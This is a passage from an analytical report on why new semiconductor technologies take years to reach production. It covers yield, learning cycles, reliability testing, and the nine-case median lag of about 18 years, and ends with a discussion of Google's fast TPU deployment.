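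| Defects per square centimeter | Yield of a 0.1 cm² test chip | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

A laboratory can therefore report a yield of 90 percent on small test chips from a process that would produce almost no working AI processors. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 65 chips of 8 square centimeters. At one defect per square centimeter, a factory would have to process about 46 wafers to get one good chip. At a tenth of that defect density, it would get 29 good chips from each wafer.

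Real yields are usually somewhat better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster on the same chips. Designers can also add spare blocks, and manufacturers can sell a processor with a few faulty cores switched off. Both methods work best for chips that repeat the same block many times.

A company can improve yield by buying more inspection tools and hiring more engineers to trace defects to their causes. It can also start selling before the yield is good, if customers will pay enough. Suppose a processed wafer costs $20,000. At a yield of 45 percent, each good AI chip costs about $700 to make, and at 5 percent it costs about $6,200. A buyer who pays tens of thousands of dollars for a processor could accept the higher cost, but a maker of phone chips could not. At 0.03 percent, each good chip costs over $900,000, which hardly any customer would pay.

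Finding the cause of a defect is slow because it could have arisen at so many steps. Making a wafer can take up to 1,400 steps, according to EMSNow, a news site for electronics manufacturers. If each step spoiled one chip in 1,000, only a quarter of the chips would survive, compared with 87 percent if each spoiled one in 10,000. Engineers therefore have to find and fix very small problems in individual steps, and they often can't tell whether a fix has worked until the wafer is finished.

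### Learning cycles

A learning cycle is one round of changing the process, running wafers through it, measuring them and deciding on the next change. Wafer processing takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) takes these figures from a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association publication and warns that they do not measure how factories perform in 2026. At 14 to 20 weeks per round, engineers can complete about three rounds a year if each must wait for the previous round's result.

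Some problems appear only in a packaged chip. Final assembly and test add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an electronic components trade association, so a round that includes them can take up to 28 weeks.

If each round of yield improvement halved the defect density, going from ten defects per square centimeter to 0.1 would take seven rounds. That is about two to two and three-quarter years at 14 to 20 weeks per round, and almost four years at 28 weeks. Real progress is less regular, but the example shows why a team that knows exactly what it wants to build can still need several years. Intel had working memory chips one to two years before volume production of its new transistors. That left time for only about three to seven full rounds, so the process used to make those chips must already have been close to the final one.

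EMSNow puts the time needed to perfect a chip's process and ramp up its yield and volume at around 24 weeks. That is less than two full rounds on an advanced process, so the figure can only apply to a new product on a process that already works.

To learn faster than three times a year, engineers often run only part of the process. To test a new gate insulator, for example, they can build simple capacitors without any of the wiring above them and have results in days or weeks. A partial run can't show how the insulator will behave after hundreds of later steps, so engineers still need full runs, but they can reserve them for candidates that have passed the short test.

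Engineers also run experiments in parallel. Wafers travel through the factory in groups called lots, and wafers in the same lot can get different versions of one step. With 24 wafers, engineers can compare eight versions at once, using three wafers for each. A factory can also store wafers with finished transistors and use them to test changes to the wiring. Or it can start a new lot every week to get results every week, though each result is for a recipe chosen at least 14 weeks earlier. Parallel lots help a lot when engineers can list the likely solutions in advance, but much less when they need one result to choose the next experiment.

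The 14 to 20 weeks are not a physical minimum either, because wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) analyzed 17 million records from a Bosch chip factory with 500 machines and identified layers for which wafers waited more than 40 hours. Factories accept the waiting because their machines are too expensive to leave idle. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and a single machine, the average wait is ρ / (1 − ρ) times the average processing time, where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait is therefore nine times the processing time if the machine is busy 90 percent of the time, but only equal to it at 50 percent.

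A company can spend money to reduce the waiting, either by building a development line with spare capacity or by sending important lots to the front of every queue. If two thirds of a 15-week run is waiting, a lot that never waited would finish in five weeks, and engineers could do ten full rounds a year. But a factory can prioritize only a few lots, because each one delays the others, and the five weeks of processing would remain. Wang's most optimistic scenario for AI-assisted hardware development up to 2031 assumes that fabrication and assembly will take only 9 percent less time.

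Measurement can also hold up a learning cycle. *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* (Gottscho, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes the transmission electron microscope as the most accurate way to find out how well a new device was made. The microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, which someone must first cut out and prepare. The paper calls this method complex, expensive and laborious, and argues for faster measurements that leave the wafer intact. More microscopes and staff would help in the meantime.

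### Variation between devices

Even on a defect-free wafer, no two transistors are exactly alike. Their threshold voltages, for instance, vary around an average, and a transistor too far from that average may switch too slowly or leak too much current. If the voltages follow a bell curve and the circuit tolerates values up to five standard deviations from the average, about 570 in every billion transistors will still fall outside the limits. At six standard deviations, about two will.

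A researcher who measures 100 transistors will probably see none that are more than three standard deviations from the average. The measurements give a good estimate of the average and spread, but almost no information about the rare extremes that determine whether a large chip works. This is one reason manufacturers build huge memory test chips, which let them test hundreds of millions of nearly identical cells and locate the bad ones.

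Some variation between transistors comes from equipment, and better equipment reduces it. Some comes from matter being made of atoms, which better equipment can't change. For example, if a channel contains 100 dopant atoms on average, the actual number typically varies by about ten from one transistor to the next. Engineers therefore need a design that depends less on dopants, such as the FinFET. Digital circuits can tolerate a fair amount of variation because each gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1. In an analog chip, variation directly affects the output unless the designer adds some form of correction.

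### Contamination and heat

A new material has to work alongside everything already on the wafer. Traces of many metals spoil transistors, because the atoms move easily through hot silicon and create places where current can leak. A machine that picks up such traces from one wafer can pass them to the next thousand. Gottscho and colleagues write that it is almost impossible to hire a commercial chip factory to perform the steps a new material requires, because of concerns about contamination and what its machines can tolerate.

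Chipmakers are reluctant to run experiments in their factories, even with familiar materials, because most factories have to operate at full capacity to stay profitable. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) put the depreciation of a modern factory at about $50 per second. An idle hour therefore costs about $180,000, not counting lost sales.

Heat limits when manufacturers can add a new material to a chip. They make the transistors first and the copper wiring afterwards. A material added early has to survive the step of more than 1,000 degrees Celsius that follows the doping of the source and drain, unless engineers change the order of the steps, as Intel did for its metal gates. A material added after the wiring usually has to be processed at about 400 degrees or less, because more heat would damage the layers below. Many crystals that work well in the laboratory grow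 only at much higher temperatures, so researchers have to find a way to grow them at lower temperatures, or to grow them elsewhere and transfer them. Either can become a separate research project.

Funders can pay for a separate laboratory where contamination does not matter. Gottscho and colleagues recommend facilities that work on "coupons", small pieces of wafer, so that researchers can try many materials cheaply. But they admit that nobody has a reliable way to turn a coupon recipe into a full-wafer recipe, a problem they call "extraordinarily complex". Gas flow, temperature and plasma all have to be uniform over an area hundreds of times larger.

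The recipe also has to become much faster. In *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization*, Panaman (2025) notes that a laboratory can fine-tune a manual process for days or weeks, while a factory needs results in seconds. In his view, the transition often requires a complete redesign. He runs a business at the materials supplier EMD Electronics that helps companies with this transition, so he has an interest in describing it as hard. But factories do need the speed, since a film that takes an hour per wafer would require dozens of machines where a factory now has one.

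### Reliability

Customers expect a processor to run for years, and no manufacturer can wait that long to find out whether it does. Engineers therefore age chips faster by heating them. Many of the processes that wear out a chip need a certain amount of energy to get started, called the activation energy, and they speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius relation. A test at the higher temperature T₂ speeds up aging, compared with normal use at T₁, by a factor of

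AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where Eₐ is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and the temperatures are in kelvins. For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, normal use at 55 degrees Celsius (328 K) and a test at 125 degrees (398 K), the factor is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then corresponds to nearly nine years of use.

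The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If it is 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the factor falls to 22, and the same six weeks correspond to only two and a half years. Engineers had decades of data on silicon dioxide, but for a new material they first have to find out how it fails and then measure the activation energy by running tests at several temperatures. They can't save time just by raising the temperature, because a chip that gets too hot begins to fail in ways that would never occur in normal use. Voltage, humidity and repeated heating and cooling cause other kinds of damage, which need separate tests.

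More money pays for testing more chips, which improves the statistics. A common qualification test uses 77 chips from each of three lots. If all 231 survive, engineers can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such chips would fail under the same conditions. But testing ten times as many chips still takes 1,000 hours. If the test reveals a weakness, engineers have to change the process, make new wafers and test again, which takes 20 to 26 weeks on an advanced process. They can do much of this while others improve the yield, but they can't finish until the process stops changing, because a later change could alter how the chips age.

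### Equipment, suppliers and design software

A factory needs many identical machines, with spare parts and service technicians, and a steady supply of very pure chemicals, whereas a laboratory can work with a single machine that its own staff built and repair. Suppliers hesitate to build a plant for a material that no chipmaker has ordered, and chipmakers hesitate to adopt a material that only one small laboratory can make. A customer with enough money can break this deadlock by guaranteeing orders, but the machine may still not work. EUV's light source was years late even though the technology had rich backers.

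FinFETs and 3D NAND, which needed few radically new machines, took far less time to develop than EUV did.

Chip designers also need to know how the new device behaves before they can use it. The manufacturer gives them a process design kit, which contains simulation models of the transistors and rules for drawing them, and usually a library of small ready-made circuits. The accuracy of the models depends on measurements that change as long as the process does. Manufacturers therefore release early versions of the kit, which designers use to start work and make corrections later. This saves time, but they may have to redo a design.

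Mistakes are common even with established design tools. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects had a first version that worked as intended, and 75 percent fell behind schedule. These figures are approximate, since respondents reported their own results and a vendor of design software sponsored the survey. Each failed version can require new masks and another 14 to 20 weeks in the factory. For a device that computes with light or analog currents, designers may have to create some of the models and tools first. More engineers can speed up this work, but they need working devices to measure.

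### Waiting for the next process node

Leading chipmakers usually introduce a major change with a new process node, because changing a process already in production would force them to requalify every product made on it. A new process takes three to four years to develop, so they have to make the main choices early. Suppose a company introduces a new process every two years and decides in 2026 what will go into its 2030 process. A material shown to work in 2027 could not enter production until 2032, even if it would have been ready sooner.

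McLellan describes a course on future 5 nm chips, held about a year and a half before he wrote, where academics presented several promising devices, including carbon nanotube transistors. Two industry experts, both from IBM as far as he remembered, then pointed out that the FinFET and copper wiring had each taken about ten years to get from academic success to volume production. On that schedule, none of the academic devices could be in volume production before about 2025, long after the 5 nm node. The experts correctly expected 5 nm chips to use copper wiring and something very like the FinFET.

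A large customer can sometimes avoid the wait by paying for a special version of a process. A product that doesn't need the smallest transistors can also be made in an older factory, where the schedule is less rigid. Both options cost money, and the second gives up some performance.

### Can money buy time?

Paolo Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel and chaired the industry's roadmap, has argued for years that more money can't speed up the path to production. In a 2017 talk reported by McLellan, he divided that path into two stages. Universities and laboratories do research for about ten years, then chipmakers and equipment companies spend about five more improving the yield and bringing the technology to market. Trying to go faster takes huge sums and usually fails. A company can pay for more people, equipment and materials, Gargini said, "but you can't buy more time". He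 advised starting early, when university research is cheap.

One of his examples concerned high-k metal gates. Sematech, an American research consortium, had a budget of up to $200 million, but its members worried about helping their competitors. imec had far less money but more freedom to choose its projects, and according to McLellan it had the new gate working by 2007, while Sematech did not. The example suggests that a bigger budget does not guarantee success, but it explains less about how the gate reached the market, because Intel already had it in production in 2007.

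The industry's spending also gives Gargini some support. Chipmakers and related companies put 22 percent of sales into research and development and 26 percent into capital investment, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the U.S. Semiconductor Industry Association. No other industry spends so much on both. If extra money could easily remove the remaining delays, companies racing each other to the next node would probably have spent it already. This argument is less convincing for technologies ten years from production, because companies spend most of their money on products they expect to sell much sooner.

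Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, says that handoffs between organizations have added years to development. In *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center*, the company compares the traditional process to a relay race, in which one organization does the research, another develops the equipment and a third runs pilot production. Its EPIC Center in Silicon Valley brings chipmakers, equipment engineers and university researchers together in one building, where they are supposed to work at the same time on technology three to four generations ahead of production.

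The promised time savings have become more specific. When it announced the center, Applied Materials (2023) expected it to save "several years" between concept and commercialization. In February 2026, Applied Materials (2026) compared this with a traditional cycle that "can take 10 to 15 years". Express Computer's later article, *Applied Materials partners with SCREEN to bring advanced wafer cleaning technologies*, repeated a claim that the center could cut the time by up to half. By October 2026, the company estimated six years instead of 10 to 12, according to UA.News' *Applied Materials unveils $5 billion EPIC center in the US*, which cites *Fortune*.

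None of these figures comes from a technology that has gone through the center. RTTNews' *Applied Materials Unveils $5 Billion EPIC Center For Semiconductor R&D* (2026) reported the center's official unveiling in October 2026. A technology that started there that month and took six years to reach the market would arrive in late 2032.

The reasoning behind the estimate is at least plausible. Suppose development consists of four stages of three years each. They take 12 years if done one after another, but six if each stage starts one year after the previous one. With this overlap, the second team starts when the first is only a third of the way through, and may spend two years preparing for a material that turns out not to work. Companies can accept this risk more easily for a small change to a known transistor than for a device based on a new principle.

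EPIC could also shorten some of the delays described above. Chipmakers are due to get access to new machines months or years before they could install them in their own factories. University researchers will be able to test whether a new material works with the ones manufacturers already use, which Applied Materials (2026) called a rare opportunity when it announced its first university partners. The center can do little to shorten reliability tests or change a chipmaker's schedule for new nodes. It may also run into the same problem as Sematech, because its partners include Intel, TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, each of which competes with at least one of the others. UA.News reports that rival memory makers will have separate testing areas. That should protect their secrets, but it also limits how much they learn from one another.

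Applied Materials has a strong financial interest in the claim. A chipmaker that develops a process on the company's machines will probably buy the same machines for its factories. The company also made the scale of its original $4 billion investment depend on US government support, and in *Applied Materials to build $4 billion R&D center in Silicon Valley*, Clarke described the center as partly a bid for subsidies. The company warns in its own press releases that the expected benefits may not materialize.

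Gottscho and colleagues, from several universities and Applied Materials' competitor Lam Research, reached a similar diagnosis in 2022. They proposed a national network of shared facilities to speed up learning cycles. This gives some independent support to the idea that scattered facilities slow development. But Lam sells equipment too, and the proposal includes no measurement of how many years such a network would save.

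People disagree about whether more money shortens development, and there is no clean test because no one has developed the same technology twice with different budgets. The best comparison may be the FinFET, which Samsung and TSMC brought to market within about four years of Intel's launch. But they had Intel's example to follow as well as money, so their speed is weak evidence that spending more speeds up development.

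Gargini's claim therefore seems too strong for the parts of development where wafers, engineers or machines are waiting for one another. A well-funded program can shorten those waits by adding capacity and running more work in parallel. His claim is more plausible where each experiment depends on the result of the last one, or where a test has to run for a fixed number of hours. Applied Materials' target of six years will be hard to check, even in the 2030s. The company said in 2023 that growing complexity was making development take longer, so even a technology that took ten years through EPIC might have taken longer without it.

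## Is there a typical lag?

In promising six years instead of 10 to 12, Applied Materials assumes that there is a usual lag. Experts' estimates of that lag range from 10 to about 25 years, mostly because they start counting from different events. The transistor, lithography and memory cases provide eight sets of dates for the same milestones, and copper wiring, which began to replace aluminum in the late 1990s, provides a ninth.

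### Copper wiring

Metal wires connect the transistors on a chip, and manufacturers long made them of aluminum. Thinner wires have higher resistance, so signal delays grew as chips shrank. Copper's resistivity is less than two thirds of aluminum's, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Adoption of the damascene method to form copper interconnect*. But copper atoms that reach the silicon spoil transistors, and chipmakers had no practical way to etch copper into fine lines.

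IBM avoided etching the copper by using a damascene process, in which the factory cuts trenches into the insulator, lines them with a metal barrier that keeps the copper in, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. According to IBM's *Copper interconnects*, sputtering, in which atoms knocked off a block of metal settle on the wafer, looked promising for the filling step before the company's scientists chose electroplating. The reason given in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* (1999) is that plated copper can fill a trench less than a micrometer wide without leaving gaps, which no other deposition method does.

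The same article dates the first wafers plated this way to the end of 1989. IBM committed to putting copper into its factories in 1995 and announced the process on 22 September 1997. Chip History's *IBM's development of copper interconnect for ICs* says that the company ramped up production in three quarters, on 220 nm processors. *Copper chip technology* (Edelstein, 1998) reported that the process had six levels of copper wiring and had passed its yield and reliability tests. In 1998 IBM announced that PowerPC processors made with the process were available.

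Copper's laboratory-to-production lag is nine years, counting from 1989, and its development lag is three. The 1989 date comes from an article written ten years later, so counting from the first publication might give a slightly shorter lag. Counting from IBM's mid-1980s work on the barrier metal would add about four years.

Some people outside IBM expected copper wiring to arrive much later than it did. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes the industry in 1995, when leading factories made 350 nm chips with mainly aluminum wiring. Its drawing of a future chip has copper wires at the 100 nm generation, which the industry's roadmap placed in 2007. The drawing does not rule out earlier use, but IBM was selling copper chips nine years before 2007. Most of IBM's rivals took longer than IBM did. In May 2000, MicroDesign Resources (2000) named Motorola, until recently IBM's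 partner, as the only other company mass-producing copper processors.

### Nine technologies on the same milestones

The table lists the cases from shortest lag to longest. High-NA EUV has no separate row because it uses the same principle as ordinary EUV. The 1989 date for immersion lithography comes from a paper that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite.

| Technology | First demonstration | Start of committed program | First volume product | Laboratory-to-production lag (years) | Development lag (years) |
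|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3D NAND | 2007 | not known | 2013 | 6 | not known |
| Copper wiring | 1989 | 1995 | 1998 | 9 | 3 |
| Strained silicon | 1991 or 1992 | not known | 2003 | 11–12 | not known |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2000 | 2009 | 2015 | 15 | 6 |
| Immersion lithography | 1989 | about 2002 | 2007 | 18 | about 5 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2007 | 2011 | 22 | about 4 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 1997 | 2019 | 33 | 22 |
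| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | by 2017 | 2025 | 37 | more than 5 |
| High-k metal gate | 1967 | not known | 2007 | 40 | not known |
| **Median** | | | | **18** | **5** |
| **Range** | | | | **6–40** | **3–22** |

The median lag from laboratory to production is 18 years, but nine cases are too few to estimate it precisely. If they were a random sample of all successful chip technologies, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median. The chance of eight or more falling on the same side would be 20 in 512, or about 4 percent. We could therefore be 96 percent confident that the true median lies between the second-shortest lag, 9 years, and the second-longest, 37 years. The real uncertainty is larger because these cases are not a random sample.

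Development lags look more regular. The median covers only the five cases with a reasonably firm start date, four of which took three to six years. Adding the less certain cases changes the median little. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* describes Intel's work on the high-k gate as a decade of research and development. Using ten years for that case would raise the median to 5.5 years, though ten is probably too long because it includes research. For the gate-all-around transistor, the table has only a lower bound.

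One reason for the regularity is that companies usually commit when they think they can solve the remaining problems. Intel had known about the FinFET for years before it committed, whereas the American EUV consortium began when nobody had a light source near the power a factory would need. A short development lag partly reflects a late commitment. A company that committed to a new device right after its first demonstration should not expect to finish in five years.

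For the five technologies with a known start date, the time before commitment was 6 years for copper, 9 for high-bandwidth memory, 11 for EUV, 13 for immersion and 18 for the FinFET. EUV was the only one whose development program took longer than the time before commitment.

### Why the experts' figures differ

The FinFET alone can support most of the published rules, depending on the starting date. It reached volume manufacturing 12 years after Berkeley's publication, 15 years after the Berkeley research began and 22 years after Hisamoto's device. A speaker could therefore use it to illustrate a rule of 10, 15 or 20 years without getting any date wrong.

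| Who gave the figure | Counting from | Years to manufacturing | What the cases give from a similar start |
|---|---|---:|---|
| IBM engineers, as McLellan remembered them | academic success | 10 | 9 for copper, 12 for the FinFET |
| Paolo Gargini | start of research | 15 | about 12 for the high-k gate, up to 15 for the FinFET |
| Sri Samavedam | demonstration of a concept | about 20 | median 18, range 6–40 |
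| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | first prototype | median 24.5, range 12–40 | median 27.5 for the same six technologies |

The IBM engineers' rule is accurate for both of their examples, copper and the FinFET. McLellan suggested that their 10 years might be the same as Gargini's 15, since research starts some time before it succeeds. On another occasion, Semiconductor Digest summarized Gargini's view as "at least 10 years", which is consistent with his 15. Both rules leave out earlier devices that nobody was trying to manufacture, such as the hafnium dioxide transistor of 1967.

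Samavedam's figure of 20 years is close to the median of 18. Based on that figure, he told IEEE Spectrum (2022) that laboratories had already demonstrated the transistor designs of 2047. Tsu-Jae King Liu of the Berkeley team agreed, but her colleague Sayeef Salahuddin thought the transistor of 2047 had not been invented yet. With a 20-year lag, researchers had until 2027 to demonstrate a design that enters production in 2047. For such a design to have been demonstrated by 2022, the lag would have to be at least 25 years, and only two of the four transistor changes in the pooled table took more than 25. Samavedam's conclusion is safer if the leading transistor of 2047 has by then been in production for ten years, since a 20-year lag would then put its demonstration in 2017.

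The median of 24.5 years comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table of transistor improvements. The lags are 12 years for strained silicon, 18 for immersion lithography, 24 for the tri-gate transistor, 25 for EUV, 34 for the gate-all-around transistor and 40 for the hafnium gate. They chose the first six major improvements of the past 20 years that came to mind, and they say their search for prototypes was not exhaustive. Any earlier prototype they missed would lengthen a lag, so their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

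Their EUV row is the least consistent. It lists ideas from the 1980s, company investment from the early 1990s and ASML's first prototype in 2006, and ends with production in 2020. A lag of 25 years doesn't exactly match any of these starting points. With the dates in the pooled table, EUV took 33 years, and the median for the same six technologies rises from 24.5 to 27.5 years.

The choice of cases matters even more than these corrections. All six are transistors or lithography methods, and adding copper wiring and the two kinds of memory lowers the median from 27.5 years to 18. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also mention a new type of magnetic read head for disk drives, not included in their table, that took about five years to get from breakthrough to mass production. They attribute the speed to the change being far simpler than replacing the transistor.

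### How quickly new lithography machines took over

A technology can remain a small part of the market for years after it reaches volume production. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) measured this later period for all ten generations of lithography machines introduced commercially between 1972 and 2009. They counted the years from each generation's first sale until its annual market share exceeded that of the previously dominant generation.

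When it went on sale, every new generation of machine could print finer features than the old one, and customers wanted finer features. Adner and Kapoor therefore looked for reasons outside the new machine. A factory also needs suitable masks and resists, and if these are not ready, it can't use the machine's full resolution. Meanwhile, better lenses, masks and resists may keep improving the old machines.

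They interviewed 32 industry experts and collected the published specifications of machines sold over more than three decades. To measure the difficulty with masks and resists, they counted articles about these problems in a trade journal, and rated the difficulty as high when a generation had more than the average of 4.6 articles. To measure how much the old machines could still improve, they compared the best old machine on sale when the new generation appeared with the best old machine sold afterwards.

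| | Old machines improved little | Old machines improved a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Masks and resists needed only modest changes** | 2, 2, 4 and 5 years | 7 years |
| **Masks or resists needed major innovation** | never, never | 11 years, 11 years, never |

Both effects slowed the transition to machines that used 248 nm light. Manufacturers first sold these machines in 1988, but existing resists could not absorb enough of the new light. The number of articles about resists for this wavelength at the industry's main conference peaked in 1994, and sales of the machines took off as researchers solved the problem. By then, an improved kind of mask had allowed the older 365 nm machines to print features as small as 350 nm, down from 500 nm. The 248 nm machines took 11 years to overtake them.

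Immersion machines took four years. They could use almost the same masks and resists as the dry 193 nm machines, which had little room left to improve. The study does not cover EUV, but EUV's conditions matched those of the slowest group.

The evidence is limited because Adner and Kapoor measured how much the old machines improved, not how much they could have improved. Manufacturers have more time and reason to improve an old machine when its successor is late, so a slow transition may cause some of the improvement that is supposed to explain it. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge this difference, and answer that their interviewees agreed about the technical limits of the old machines. Still, they studied only ten transitions in one industry, so their result is more a plausible explanation than a precise forecast.

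One of Adner and Kapoor's predictions also failed. They expected a long delay followed by rapid adoption when the old machine can hardly improve and the new one still lacks suitable masks or resists. Electron-beam and x-ray machines were in this position in the late 1970s, but neither ever took over. Another optical generation went on sale in 1978 and overtook the old machines in five years, before anyone had solved the problems with electron-beam and x-ray machines.

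The median of the seven completed transitions is five years. If the three generations that never took over are counted as taking longer than the other seven, the median of all ten is nine years. Leaving out those three would make the typical transition look almost twice as fast.

### Technologies that never reached the factory

All nine technologies in the pooled table reached volume production, so their lags can't be used to estimate the chance that a new device will do so. Even Adner and Kapoor's study of ten generations includes only those whose machines were sold, so it leaves out ion-beam and electron-projection lithography, which never got beyond research and development.

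In May 2000, MicroDesign Resources reported that a breakthrough in electron projection at IBM might lead to a commercial machine from Nikon by early 2003 and make EUV unnecessary. EUV, the favorite at the time, reached volume production 16 years after the date projected for Nikon's machine. Anyone collecting cases today will include EUV but can easily overlook electron projection, which failed, although both were candidates for the same job in 2000.

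Some devices that have not reached manufacturing are still under development. In a carbon nanotube transistor, the channel is a tiny tube of carbon atoms. Researchers reported the first working ones in 1998, so as of 2026 their lag is at least 28 years. In 2017, Gargini expected nanotubes to become the industry's long-term switch if the manufacturing problems could be solved. In a tunnel transistor, the gate controls electrons that tunnel through a barrier, so a smaller change in voltage can switch it on. According to McLellan, Gargini said that this transistor had emerged "as a real thing" by 2010, so its lag is at least 16 years.

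Leaving out these censored cases would make the typical lag look too short, and so would treating 28 and 16 years as completed lags. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it. The share of technologies still waiting for production after t years is

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over all production dates up to t

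where n is the number of technologies still under observation just before a production date, and d is the number that reach production on it.

Adding the nanotube and tunnel transistors brings the total to 11 technologies. After 15 years, four have reached production and 7/11, or 64 percent, have not. The tunnel transistor leaves the calculation after 16 years because its future is unknown, so six technologies remain. Immersion lithography reaches production after 18 years, which lowers the share not yet in production to 64 × 5/6, or 53 percent. The FinFET reaches production after 22 years, which lowers the share to 53 × 4/5, or 42 percent. The share first falls below half at this point, so the median lag is 22 years instead of 18.

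Two additional devices are surely too few, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list graphene transistors, magnetic computing, negative-capacitance transistors and several other candidates to replace the ordinary transistor. To see how much the number matters, suppose every added device has gone 28 years without reaching volume manufacturing, as the nanotube transistor has.

| Unmanufactured devices added to the nine cases | Median by the Kaplan–Meier method (years) | Median if none of them ever reaches production (years) |
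|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 33 | none |

The two medians agree at first because the added devices have already waited longer than most of the successful ones took. With ten devices added, the medians differ completely. Beyond 28 years, the Kaplan–Meier calculation is based only on EUV, the gate-all-around transistor and the high-k gate. All three reached production within 40 years, so the calculation assumes that every device still waiting will too. This is far too optimistic for devices that their developers have abandoned. If none of the ten ever reaches production, only nine of the 19 technologies succeed, which is less than half, so the whole group has no median lag.

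Nobody can say which row is closest to reality, because laboratories publish far more devices than anyone tries to manufacture, and any count depends on whether a slightly different transistor is classed as a new technology or a new version of an old one. The median of 18 years applies only to technologies that will eventually succeed, and these cases can't be used to estimate a new laboratory device's chance of success.

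### Have lags become longer?

The lags seem to have grown over time when the nine technologies are sorted by the year production began. Copper and strained silicon, the first to enter production, took 9 and about 12 years, while EUV and the gate-all-around transistor, the most recent, took 33 and 37. But the same lags seem to have shrunk when sorted by the year of first demonstration, from 40 years for the device demonstrated in 1967 to 6 years for the one demonstrated in 2007.

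The lags appear to get shorter mostly because the table leaves out technologies that haven't yet reached volume manufacturing. A technology first demonstrated in 2007 can be included by 2026 only if it took 19 years or less.

The apparent lengthening could easily be chance. Among the 35 pairs of technologies that entered production in different years, the later one had the longer lag in 24. If there were no trend, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The nine cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes. For example, Intel's high-k gate made its FinFET easier to manufacture, and immersion lithography gave chipmakers a reason to wait for EUV.

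The earliest transistor reached the market far faster than any of these technologies. Spencer and Seitz date it to 1947, and *The Ultimate Transistor Timeline* dates the first sales to 1948. But the product then was a single transistor, so a laboratory that could make working ones was already close to having something to sell.

The timeline also suggests that the invention of new transistor types slowed between 1970 and 2000, probably because shrinking the existing transistor made computers faster at no extra cost. That would also explain the long lags of the FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor, so those lags don't show that engineers became slower at developing new devices.

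Development lags would be a better test of whether newer technologies take longer, but start dates are firm for only five. In the order they entered production, the lags are three years for copper, five for immersion, four for the FinFET, six for high-bandwidth memory and 22 for EUV. Apart from EUV, the lags increase slightly at most, and an error of a year or two in the start dates could account for the increase.

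The lithography transitions show that extending such a series can mislead. In order of introduction, the generations that took over needed 2, 2, 5, 7, 11 and 11 years to do so. A forecaster who continued the trend would have expected the next generation, immersion, to need 11 years or more, but it took over in 4.

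## How fast do new chips reach data centers when the manufacturing process already exists?

Immersion lithography overtook the older machines in only four years, partly because it could use almost the same masks and resists. A new chip design has a similar advantage if a contract chipmaker can build it with a process that already works. The designer starts with reliable transistors, known yields and finished design software, so the main work left is to design the chip, write software for it and find customers. Google, Cerebras and Groq introduced new AI processors this way. Silicon photonics and silicon interposers are intermediate cases, because factories make them with ordinary chipmaking tools but first had to learn to build structures that ordinary chips lack.

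### Google's fifteen-month chip

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) went from the start of the project to running in data centers in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for its data centers since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare computers. The company developed the TPU in response to a 2013 projection that its data centers would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

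The first TPU only handled inference, which means running a neural network that has already learned its task. Most of that work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running sum, 700 million times per second. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately, this gives

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

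Each unit also passes its data on to its neighbor, so the chip reads its memory less often and saves power.

Google had little time for mistakes, because one pass through the factory, including assembly and testing, would have taken four or five of the 15 months. The engineers therefore kept the design simple. They put the TPU on a card that plugs into an existing server, like a graphics processing unit (GPU), and had the server send it instructions. They left out circuits for skipping zeros because these would have delayed deployment. They also used a 28 nm process, although the Intel processors in the same servers were already made at 22 nm.

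According to Jouppi and colleagues, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and the ordinary processor Google was using at the time. Google took these measurements itself, on its own programs, and strict limits on response time put the GPU at a disadvantage. Slow memory held back the TPU on four of the six programs in the test, and using the GPU's memory in the TPU would have tripled the speed it achieved.

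Google could accept such compromises because it was its own customer. Six programs made up 95 percent of the work, and their code could already run on GPUs. Google also owned the servers and the buildings. It never sold the first TPU, so 2015 marks the first volume product only if large-scale internal use counts.

Later TPUs could also train neural networks, and Google connected more and more of them into single systems.

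| TPU generation | Year of introduction | Chips in the largest single system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second | 2017 | 256 |
| Third | 2018 | 1,024 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 4,096 |
| Fifth (v5p) | 2023 | 8,960 |
| Seventh (Ironwood) | 2025 | 9,216 |

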